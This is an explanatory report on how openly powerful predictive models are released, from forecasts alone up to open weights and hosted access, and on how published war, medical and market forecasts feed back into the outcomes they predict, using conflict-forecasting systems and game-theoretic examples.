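# Open and closed release of powerful predictive models: incentives and security effects

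## What a predictive model is, and what can be published

A predictive model is a system that uses data to estimate things that are unknown or have not happened yet. Weather services run such models, banks use them to estimate which borrowers will default, and researchers use them to estimate where wars will break out. The large language models behind chatbots are also predictive models, because they are trained to predict text. The owner of a model can publish everything and let anyone check, improve or misuse it, or withhold everything and rely on its own staff to find faults. People usually call these "open" and "closed" release, though most arrangements fall in between.

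A predictive model produces forecasts, which are stated probabilities or values for future events. One such model is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. An example of a forecast is PRIO's (2025) prediction that fighting involving a government would kill about 4,300 people in Sudan in 2026. Models of war mostly predict either the risk that violence occurs or its expected intensity, a distinction drawn in *The role of theory in conflict prediction* (Mittermaier, 2026). According to PRIO, VIEWS does both, estimating each month the number of deaths 1 to 36 months ahead and the probability that the fighting will pass given thresholds.

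### How a model trained on text can forecast events

*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (Von der Maase, 2025) describes a neural network that predicts how many people will be killed in fighting across Africa and the Middle East, on grid cells about 55 km across, using only the record of past deaths. Von der Maase compares the task to guessing the next frame of a film. Each month is an image of the globe in which a pixel's value is the number of people killed in fighting at that spot, and someone who has seen the first 100 images could make a decent guess at the 101st.

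A language model does something similar with words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Training adjusts the model until the tokens that actually came next receive high probabilities. Much of the training text describes events, so the model can only predict it well by learning regularities in those events, such as what tends to follow a failed coup or how often sitting presidents win. When asked whether a ceasefire will hold until December, the model produces an answer and a probability by the same process it uses to continue a sentence. An AI forecaster is a language model used this way, usually with a fixed procedure for arriving at the probability and with search tools, since its training text stops at some date.

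That procedure matters because there are two ways to get a probability out of a language model. One can ask for a number or read off the probabilities the model assigns to the words of each possible answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats these as different measurements, each with some signal. They can also be badly wrong. In one case from *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), a language model had to choose between three market states, "Bull", "Bear" and "Crisis", with starting probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. It put almost all of its raw word probability on "Bear", while an independent reference model put most of the probability on "Bull". A correction fitted on separate cases recovered much of what was missing. So two people with the same language model can have quite different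 forecasters, depending on what they have built around it.

### Five things an owner can publish

Suppose a research institute has a model that estimates each country's probability of war in the coming month. In *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024) give a workable definition of war, which they use for their public site conflictforecast.org: half a death from organised violence per million inhabitants in a month. For country A, which has 40 million inhabitants, that means 20 deaths. The institute's estimate for country A has just risen from 5 to 20 per cent.

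The least the institute can publish is that forecast. Readers can act on it at once. An aid agency can move grain, an investor can sell the country's bonds, and a neighbouring army can reinforce the border. Checking it is harder, since a 20 per cent forecast is compatible with both war and peace. A proper check requires a long record of forecasts, usually judged by the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. The forecast for country A scores 0.04 if peace holds and 0.64 if war comes. Even a full record can mislead. If war occurs in 2 of every 100 country-months, someone who always answers "zero" gets an excellent score of 0.02 without ever warning of a war. A rival could train an imitation on years of published forecasts, a practice called distillation. Country A's government can try to manipulate the forecast, but it has to do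 so without access to the model.

Someone with the method and code can see what changes the risk estimate. Mueller and colleagues describe theirs in detail. Software sorts more than 6 million news documents into 15 topics, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose answers the program combines) turns the topic shares and the history of violence into a risk estimate. A reader can look for mistakes in this, dispute the threshold, or build an altered version for another purpose. Mueller and colleagues also explain that their text-only variant reacts much more strongly to changes in the news than the variant that includes past violence. Other researchers need to know this, but it might also be useful to a government that controls its newspapers.

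A reader who has a model's code but not its data can inspect the model but not rebuild it, and the model's owner often has no right to share the data. An early version of VIEWS included figures from a commercial supplier, Political Risk Services. The VIEWS developers could not publish these figures and promised in *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022) to drop them from the final version. Mueller and colleagues download their articles from Factiva, a commercial news archive, and publish the topic shares derived from them. An outsider can therefore rerun the last step of the forecast but would need the articles to redo the first.

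Sources disagree about how open such systems are. *ViEWS* (2019), the paper that introduced the Oslo–Uppsala system, set out to be "maximally transparent", and PRIO (2026) gave the project top marks for transparency, citing its public forecasts, data feed and production code. *Beyond Closed Doors*, a 2025 thesis, reports limited access to VIEWS data and calls conflictforecast.org partly closed. Neither assessment is strong evidence, because PRIO was grading itself and the thesis makes its criticism in general terms. *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024), co-written by the leader of the VIEWS team, Hegre, is stronger evidence. It found that the field needs better access to data and code.

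A developer can also publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A random forest has branching rules instead of weights, but the same points apply. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately on any input and check whether the published forecasts came from it. They can also fine-tune it by training it further on new data, perhaps to predict protests instead of wars. Finally, they can test which inputs would change a forecast. For example, Country A's interior ministry could feed the model a thousand imaginary months of news to see which ones bring the forecast back down from 20 per cent to 5.

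How much publishing the weights adds depends on what else is public and on how much training costs. If the institute has already released its code and data, another research group could probably retrain the war model at modest cost, so withholding the weights would hide very little. Training a leading language model, however, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. Few outsiders could repeat that training even if they had the code and data.

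Finally, the institute can offer hosted access, keeping the model on its own servers and letting others send in questions. A user can ask what would happen to country A's risk if food prices doubled, and can test the model on cases the institute never thought of. The interior ministry can still run its thousand rehearsals, but the institute can see them in its logs and close the account. A data feed alone does not provide hosted access. Uppsala University advertises an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, for downloading VIEWS data. This supplies finished forecasts, so a user who wants to run the model on hypothetical inputs has to use the code.

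### From fully withheld to fully open

The idea of a scale between the two extremes comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which sets out six levels of access to AI systems: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. More open access makes outside audits and research easier, but makes misuse harder to control. Solaiman also stresses that withholding systems concentrates power in the few companies able to build them. The table follows a later, seven-level version used by Bengio and colleagues, with Solaiman's example in the last row.

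| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly, and may not know that the model exists | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model without holding a copy | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
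| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of this without restrictions on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

A single scale of openness simplifies the options. Staged release, which Bengio and colleagues leave out of their levels, is a schedule for moving along the scale. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Researchers can also disagree about where a model belongs on the scale. Solaiman counted BLOOM as fully open, but Bengio and colleagues put it one level lower because its licence restricts use.

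An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Open-source software traditionally also comes with its full source code and a licence that lets people use and modify it more or less freely. Most AI models that journalists call open-source do not meet this definition, because their developers withhold the training code and data. Llama, for instance, came with a restrictive licence and only the code needed to run it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can change such a model but cannot reproduce it from scratch. They also doubt that licences restrain determined users, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

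*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out a theory of hosted access. It treats a model as both information, a file that people can copy, and a tool that does something. An owner can let people use the tool in limited ways while keeping the file. Shevlane argues that publishing only part of the file cannot achieve the same result, because nobody can find a portion that is enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose output was often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Some users could not make it work at all, while others found substitute code online and gained full use of the model.

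To maintain structured access, the owner needs rules on who may use the model and for what, and barriers that stop users from modifying or rebuilding it to escape those rules. Hosting the model makes both easier but does not guarantee either. Solaiman notes that attackers can exploit some systems through queries alone.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

An owner who hosts a model can change its filters, monitor how people use it, bar a user or switch it off. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the break in the scale at the point where the weights become downloadable, because the owner then loses all these powers. Websites such as Hugging Face, where developers post models, can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. If the developer later fixes a flaw,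 users don't have to install the corrected version. They can also strip out safeguards, meaning the training and filters that stop a model from helping with harm.

A model's owner does not always decide how it is released. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, beginning with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

Forecasts and methods can't be taken back either once people have read them. But a forecast for March is useless by April, while a set of weights keeps working as long as someone has a computer to run it on. Shevlane thinks the ability to revoke access is especially valuable because developers are poor at judging in advance what a technology will do. That seems right, but an institute that can shut out a warlord can also shut out an aid agency, perhaps under pressure from its own government. A downloaded copy protects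 the agency against that.

### Who is affected

Most arguments about release depend on who receives what is released. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates the laboratory that owns a model from two groups of defenders and two groups of adversaries. This division also applies to forecasts, with one addition.

The owner is the institute, company or government that holds the model. Allied users are those the owner admits early or exclusively, such as a friendly foreign ministry that sees the war forecasts first. Distributed defenders are the many people outside that group who would use the model for protection if they had it. For war forecasts, they include local mediators and small aid groups. For a model that finds software flaws, they are the thousands of volunteers and firms who maintain the world's code. Commey stresses their variety as well as their number, since they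 work in languages and places that a few chosen partners would never reach.

Well-resourced adversaries, such as a hostile state or a large criminal group, can often get a comparable capability by building it, stealing it, or using a rival's model. Opportunistic misusers act only if the tool is cheap and easy to get, so publication mainly changes how many of them there are. Zhang lists traits that distinguish adversaries in practice, including technical skill, money, organisation and how long they can wait. Marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow, depends on the adversary, because one with a good substitute gains little from the release.

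This report adds the people being predicted, who do not appear in Commey's model. In country A these are the government, the rebels and everyone who lives between them. Unlike the weather, they can read a forecast about themselves and change what they do. Roles can also overlap. The government of country A, for example, may be an allied user of forecasts about neighbouring countries and a subject of the forecast about its own.

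Each of the five things an owner can publish may change different people's behaviour and benefit different people. Publishing the 20 per cent forecast for country A might bring mediators there sooner, while publishing the formula behind it might mostly help a government that wants a lower score without making the country safer. The effects also depend on the model. Publishing the weights of a small war model adds almost nothing when its code and data are already public, but publishing those of a large language model could give a small criminal gang something it could not get any other way.

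## How a published forecast changes the outcome it forecasts

People who react to a forecast of war can change the risk of war. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave the best-known account of how this happens. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. So many of them believe it and withdraw their money that the bank fails, though it would otherwise have survived for years. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation that prompts new behaviour that makes the view come true. He thought such errors last because the prophet can cite what happened as proof that he was right all along.

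Merton mentioned the opposite of the self-fulfilling prophecy only in a footnote. He called it the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. The usual term now is "self-defeating", and people use both "self-fulfilling" and "self-defeating" for forecasts that were sound when made. A forecast of war is self-fulfilling if people's reactions make war more likely, and self-defeating if they make it less likely.

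### Whether a published forecast can be right

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, argued that under fairly mild conditions a published forecast can be accurate even if publishing it changes the outcome. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sums up their argument in the equation p = R(P), where P is the published prediction, p is the resulting value, and R describes how people react. The prediction is correct when p equals P.

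Suppose conditions in country A have worsened, and its risk of war next month would be 0.6 if nobody published a forecast. Donors send more aid the higher the published risk f, and the aid lowers the true risk to 0.6 − 0.5f. If the institute publishes 0.6, the true risk falls to 0.3, half the forecast. If it publishes 0.3, less aid arrives and the true risk is 0.45. The forecast is accurate only if f = 0.6 − 0.5f, which gives f = 0.4.

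Now suppose country A is fairly safe, with a 0.1 risk of war, but a published warning makes people hoard food and join militias, raising the risk to 0.1 + 0.6f, where f is the published forecast. The accurate forecast is then 0.25. The institute could build a flawless record by publishing 0.25 for every such country, even though publishing made war two and a half times as likely in each of them.

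Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that an accurate forecast exists whenever the reaction to forecasts is bounded and continuous, meaning that it has limits and that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Their proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, but a graph is enough for a single probability. The graph has the published risk on the horizontal axis and the true risk on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal, and any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere.

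If the risk jumps when the published forecast crosses some threshold, there may be no accurate forecast to publish, however good the model. Suppose a single donor sends aid only if the forecast is at least 0.5, and the aid cuts the risk from 0.6 to 0.2. Any forecast below 0.5 is too low, because the risk stays at 0.6, and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high, because the risk falls to 0.2. If there were many donors instead, with cut-offs spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, the risk would fall steadily over that range and a forecast of 0.4 would be accurate. Whether it is reasonable to assume that the risk changes continuously with the forecast therefore depends on who is reacting. The assumption seems reasonable for thousands of voters or depositors, but doubtful for one ministry with a written trigger.

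The argument also does not strictly need continuity, since it still holds if the outcome jumps upward as the forecast rises. Suppose Merton's bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance if the forecast is 50 per cent or higher, because depositors then run. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 99 per cent are both accurate. The forecaster decides which one comes true by publishing it, and accuracy alone gives no reason to choose the one in which the bank probably survives.

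Even when an accurate forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If donors have grown sceptical and the risk in country A falls by only 0.2f, the accurate forecast is 0.5, and an institute that still publishes 0.4 will see a risk of 0.52. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) examines this problem for a forecaster whose predictions guide a policymaker. It finds that a forecaster who knows exactly how the policymaker will react does best to correct for the reaction in full, which leaves the forecast unbiased. A forecaster who is unsure generally does best with a biased forecast, accepting some error on average in return for less variable errors.

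Economists have disagreed about the significance of the 1954 result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that, in principle, most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. In Palacio-Vera's model, people can revise their expectations after each error. They are either "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do (such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam), or "trackers", who do the same as others (such as depositors in a bank run). If there are enough hermits and a correct private forecast is possible, a correct public forecast is also possible, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe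 it. When nearly everyone is a tracker, the forecaster's credibility matters most.

### What happens when a model learns from its own effects

An institute that published a war probability of 0.6 for many countries like A, and then saw war in only 30 per cent of them, would normally retrain its model on the new data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of such retraining in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, but they write D(θ) for the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. The model's average error on D(θ), which they call performative risk, is their measure of how well it performs.

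A model is performatively stable if, on the data that it brings about, no other model would have a lower error, so retraining on that data returns the same model. For the donors who send aid in proportion to the forecast, the stable forecast is 0.4. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's error on the data that it would itself bring about.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. For a single probability judged by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be less than 1. This means that raising the published risk by 0.1 must change the true risk by less than 0.1. The proportional donors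 meet this condition because their ε is 0.5. Starting from 0.6, retraining produces forecasts of 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and 0.4125, and each miss is half the size of the one before.

| Reaction to a published risk f | Accurate forecast | Retraining, starting from the risk if nothing is published |
|---|---|---|
| Aid lowers the risk to 0.6 − 0.5f | 0.4 | Settles at 0.4 |
| Alarm raises the risk to 0.1 + 0.6f | 0.25 | Settles at 0.25 |
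| One donor acts at 0.5, cutting the risk from 0.6 to 0.2 | None | Alternates between 0.6 and 0.2 |
| Many donors, with cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 | Alternates between 0.6 and 0.2 |
| Depositors run at 0.5, raising the risk from 0.05 to 0.99 | 0.05 and 0.99 | Stays at 0.05 |

With many donors, 0.4 is an accurate forecast, but in the range where donors start to act, a change of 0.1 in the forecast moves the risk by 0.2. Even an institute that started at 0.41 would drift away from 0.4 and eventually swing between warnings and reassurance. The model would look unreliable to outsiders, and more data would not help.

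Stable models are not always optimal. If publishing a forecast f causes alarm that raises the risk to 0.1 + 0.6f, the accurate forecast of 0.25 has an expected Brier score of 0.19, whereas a false forecast of zero keeps people calm and has a better expected score of 0.10. With a yes-or-no event, this gap can appear even when the forecaster knows exactly how people will react, because the forecast changes how uncertain the event is. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when reactions are weak and the error function has a suitable shape. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal without these conditions, and develop ways to search for the optimal model directly.

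The optimal model may not be one that anyone should want. In the alarm example, the best-scoring forecast also keeps the peace. In the bank example, a forecast of 0.05 has an expected Brier score of 0.05 and a forecast of 0.99 has an expected score of 0.01. Lower is better, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would publish 0.99 and start the run. The Brier score rewards a forecast that makes the outcome nearly certain, even if that outcome is a disaster.

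### What the evidence shows

Researchers have worked out the consequences most fully in medicine, though mostly in theory. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. It then reserves radiotherapy for patients with good forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the wrong patients.

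The hospital might not notice the harm, because the model can appear to improve as more patients die. Suppose that 70 per cent of patients with slow tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40 per cent of patients with fast tumours survive that long with it and 20 per cent without. Once the hospital adopts the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast tumours, 20 more of every 100 die within six months. The gap in survival between the groups widens from 30 points to 50, which makes survivors easier to tell apart from non-survivors. Doctors usually measure this with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. If the groups are the same size, the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

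In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that such harmful models can arise with ordinary treatment effects, sometimes while AUC rises by more than 0.1. They also describe the reverse, in which a helpful model appears to get worse. If doctors give an effective drug to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, those patients have fewer heart attacks, the model's AUC can fall, and the hospital might withdraw a model that was saving lives. They used no patient data, and their proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Their results show that accuracy after deployment can't establish that a model is safe, but not how often real models do this kind of harm.

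Their result on calibration is perhaps more surprising. A model is calibrated if, for example, the event happens in 30 per cent of the cases to which it assigns a 30 per cent risk. They prove that if a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after doctors start using it, then using it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Likewise, a model that correctly estimated country A's risk without publication as 0.6 can stay correct after publication only if nobody acts on the forecast in a way that changes the risk.

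*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose chance of survival is below 10 per cent according to a model, and the model gives people who have had stem-cell transplants a chance below that threshold. Their survival may then get worse because they never receive ECMO, and doctors would not notice if better machines had made the treatment worthwhile for them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can do harm even when it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors stop treating a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction doesn't harm that patient, but the doctors lose the chance to learn whether they were right.

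There is much less evidence outside medicine, and for elections even the direction of the effect is unsettled. A published poll can be self-fulfilling, by drawing voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect), or self-defeating, by drawing them to the runner-up (an underdog effect). *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* reports that which effect is the norm "continues to be disputed" and might depend on the country and on whether voters are reacting to polls or to real results from places that voted earlier. For epidemics and wars, the direction may be easier to guess, since people tend to avoid infection and donors tend to send help. The size of the effect is much harder to measure, because a government that acts on a forecast is usually acting on a lot of other information too.

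AI forecasters may make these effects more serious, though the case for this also rests on argument rather than data. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, warns that AI forecasts could become self-fulfilling by influencing decision-makers, markets or public sentiment. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, also list self-fulfilling effects among the field's challenges. One reason for concern is that people who consult the same few models will probably react in the same direction at the same time.

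### Why a warning that worked looks like a false alarm

If the institute publishes a risk of war of 0.6 for each of ten countries like A, and aid then cuts each country's risk to 0.3, an average of three countries go to war instead of six. The forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 per cent every time. If the institute had not published the forecasts, there would have been six wars on average and an expected score of 0.24.

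Nobody can tell a valuable warning from an exaggerated one using forecasts and outcomes alone. Suppose an institute issues ten warnings that each put the risk of war at 60 per cent, and three wars follow. The warnings may have been accurate and prompted aid that prevented some of the wars. But the true risk may have been 30 per cent all along and the aid useless, and the record would be the same.

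The institute could publish 0.4, which is accurate given the aid that a forecast of 0.4 brings, and its score would recover to 0.24. But four countries would then go to war instead of three. Overstating the risk keeps one more country out of war, at least until donors notice the pattern and start to discount the warnings. If their response fell to 0.2f, like that of the sceptical donors, even a warning of 0.6 would leave nearly five countries at war.

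### How far conditional and causal forecasts help

The institute could publish two conditional forecasts for country A, a risk of 0.6 if no aid arrives and 0.3 if a specified package of aid does. If the aid arrives and peace holds, critics can no longer fault the institute for the 0.6, since its condition was never met. The fixed-point problem also disappears, provided that publication affects the risk only through that aid. If the forecast also frightens investors or prompts a rival to mobilise, both risks will change.

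The institute could base these forecasts on how often war followed when countries like A received aid, but donors tend to send aid to the places in most danger, which can make aid look harmful. Suppose 100 countries are in serious danger, with a 0.6 risk of war without aid and 0.3 with it, and another 100 are in mild danger, with a risk of 0.1 without aid and 0.05 with it. Donors help 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Of the 100 countries that receive aid, 25 go to war, compared with 20 of the 100 that do not. The forecast "25 per cent if aid arrives, 20 per cent if it doesn't" would score well as long as donors behaved the same way. A reader who took it as advice would cancel the aid, although aid halves the risk in both groups.

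A causal forecast estimates what would happen if somebody supplied the aid, whatever the donors would otherwise have done. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend causal models for treatment decisions, but these models need either large randomised trials or data that record everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Hospitals can sometimes meet these requirements. Nobody can randomise aid across countries on the brink of war, and donors often act on private information that datasets don't record, so causal forecasts of war will depend heavily on assumptions. Once the aid has arrived, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

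Testing the effect of the forecast itself may be easier. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) treats putting a model into use as an intervention, and defines the deployment effect as the difference between the outcomes expected with and without the model. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues can't express this difference, since it covers only worlds in which some model is in use. In medicine, van Amsterdam and colleagues say that the best way to measure the effect is a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, and compares their patients' outcomes. An aid agency could similarly give forecasts of local violence to a randomly chosen half of its field offices. Comparing the two halves would show whether the warnings saved lives, even if they all looked like false alarms.

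*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes an easier way to correct retraining, by giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from, and the remaining cases may be unusual. With war forecasts, they would tend to be countries that nobody cared enough about to help.

### Whether secrecy avoids the problem

The institute's forecasts can change outcomes even if it keeps them private. The hospital in the radiotherapy example never published its forecasts, but they harmed patients because doctors acted on them. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank that estimates a high risk of default charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The applicant may never learn what the estimate was. Likewise, if a foreign ministry holds the only forecast for country A and sends the aid itself, the risk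 is still 0.6 − 0.5f and the accurate forecast is still 0.4.

Keeping a forecast secret changes who reacts to it. Suppose that country A's risk of war is 0.5 if nobody acts, and that the ministry's own aid lowers it by 0.4f, where f is the forecast probability of war. If the forecast stays secret, the accurate figure is 0.36. If publishing it would also cause a panic that adds 0.3f, the accurate public forecast is 0.45, and the ministry has a good reason to keep it secret. But if publishing it would bring in other donors, whose aid lowers the risk by another 0.3f, the accurate public forecast is 0.29, and secrecy makes war more likely. Which case applies depends on the country and the audience, so a general policy of openness or secrecy will get some cases wrong.

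Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Merton wrote that self-fulfilling prophecies perpetuate a "reign of error", and that seems especially likely when the same organization makes the forecast, acts on it and checks it. If a bank charges customers high interest because its model rates them as risky, and the high rates push them into default, the defaults will appear to confirm the model every year. When forecasts are published, outsiders can at least compare the places that got a warning with the places that didn't.

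A secret forecast leaves the outcome unchanged only if nobody acts on it. Such forecasts would be useful for testing a model, because an institute could seal them and later score them against outcomes they had not influenced. For country A, this would mean estimating a 60 per cent risk of war and not telling anyone who could help.

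## How shared and secret forecasts affect rivals in a crisis

Donors react mainly to a forecast of war itself, but each of two governments on the verge of fighting must also consider whether the other has seen the forecast and how it will react. A forecast that would help either government if it faced no rival can therefore leave both worse off.

### Why information can't hurt one person but can hurt two

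Suppose a foreign ministry has staff in country A, where the risk of war is 20 per cent. Evacuating them means a loss of 10, and leaving them there means a loss of 40 if war comes. Without a forecast, the ministry leaves them in place, with an expected loss of 8. Now suppose a forecaster can separate dangerous months, a third of the total, with a 50 per cent risk of war, from quiet months with a 5 per cent risk. The ministry evacuates only in dangerous months, and its expected loss falls to about 4.7. A worse forecaster might not change any decision, but the expected loss would not rise above 8, because the ministry can ignore the forecast.

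The statistician David Blackwell proved the general version in the early 1950s. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) restates it for problems with finitely many possibilities. One source of information is at least as good as another for every lone decision-maker exactly when the second is a "garbling" of the first, meaning that adding random noise to the first could produce the second. The theorem assumes that the ministry knows how reliable its forecaster is, and a ministry that trusts a bad forecaster can end up worse off.

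More information never hurts a person deciding alone, but it can hurt two people who compete. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give the example of two players who guess the colour of a hidden card, one after the other. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player names the opposite of the first player's guess, and each expects $3. When both know it, both name it and get $2. They would be better off if neither had looked, but once both know the colour, naming it is each player's best move. If only the second player knows, she expects $4 and the first player $1. Compared with neither knowing, she gains if she alone knows the colour and loses if both do.

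Being able to see a rival's move can leave a player worse off and the rival better off. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes two manufacturers choosing how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one chooses first and the other sees the choice, the first makes 6, the second can do no better than make 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The second firm would like to threaten to make 4 regardless, but the first would not believe it. A government with excellent surveillance could be in the same position, because a rival can move troops into disputed land, confident that the government will notice them and back down.

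Extra information can hurt the player who receives it, but not in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A battle is close to zero-sum, which helps explain why armies hide their plans. The decision to start a war is not zero-sum, because both sides lose something by fighting.

### When a public forecast destroys insurance or crowds out better information

A forecast can also do harm by arriving too early. Suppose a flood will destroy the harvest of one of two villages, each equally likely, and the other will bring in 100 sacks. The villages can agree in advance to share, so that each is sure of 50. If a forecaster announces before they sign which village will flood, the safe village has no reason to sign. If a harvest's value to a village is the square root of the number of sacks, sharing is worth about 7.1 to each village, while an even chance of 100 sacks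 or none is worth only 5. Judged from before it came out, the forecast makes both villages worse off, even though the total harvest is the same.

*The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) is best known for this argument. It also points out that a trader who learned the news first could profit even though society gained nothing. The result assumes that nobody can do anything useful with the forecast. If the warning let the doomed village save 18 sacks or more, it would be worth the lost insurance. If the forecast came after the villages had signed their insurance agreement, it would do no harm. Military alliances are also a kind of insurance, so two small countries might promise to defend each other only as long as neither knows which of them a neighbour will attack.

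Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, found that a public forecast can also do harm because people rely on it too heavily. Suppose analysts in many allied ministries are estimating how many troops a neighbour has mobilised. Each has a private source, and all read the same public forecast. They want to be accurate, but they also put a weight r on being close to their colleagues' estimates. Being close to the consensus only moves credit from one analyst to another, so the alliance as a whole benefits only from accuracy.

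Let α be the precision of the public forecast and β that of each private source, where precision is one divided by the error variance. An analyst who cared only about accuracy would give the public forecast a weight of α/(α + β). In Morris and Shin's equilibrium, the weight is α/(α + β(1 − r)), where r is how much analysts care about matching one another. This weight is larger because everyone knows that everyone else has read the forecast. With r = 0.75, β = 1 and α = 0.1, analysts give the public forecast a weight of 29 per cent instead of 9 per cent. Their mean squared error is 1.33, compared with 1 if the public forecast did not exist.

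Making the public forecast slightly more accurate does further harm if α/β is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r). This can happen only if r is above one half, meaning that analysts care more about agreeing than about being right. Svensson (2006) pointed out that the right-hand side is never more than one eighth, so the public forecast would have to be less than an eighth as precise as private information. He thought this unlikely for a central bank, which is the sort of institution Morris and Shin's readers had in mind, and concluded that their model mostly favours openness. The case for openness is weaker when the comparison is with having no public forecast at all. In the example, the analysts do worse with the forecast than without it until it is half as precise as their own sources.

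In a crisis, a public model might be much less accurate than an army's knowledge of its own troops. But it's less clear that intelligence analysts care more about agreeing than about being right. Agreement also helps allies act together, which the theoretical model leaves out.

### How a shared forecast can make peace

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight when settling beforehand would spare both sides the costs of war. Suppose countries A and B dispute a province worth 1 to each. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost A cA and B cB. War is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B, so both would do better than war under any split in which A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists whenever the two governments agree on p, can divide the province or compensate each other, and aren't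 risk-seeking.

When rivals disagree about who would win a war, there can be no deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a province, and war would cost each of them 0.1 of its value. A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A then demands at least 0.6 of the province and B concedes at most 0.5, so they can't agree. If a forecaster they both trust publishes an estimate of 0.5, A will accept 0.4 and B will concede 0.6, and both would prefer any split between those figures to war.

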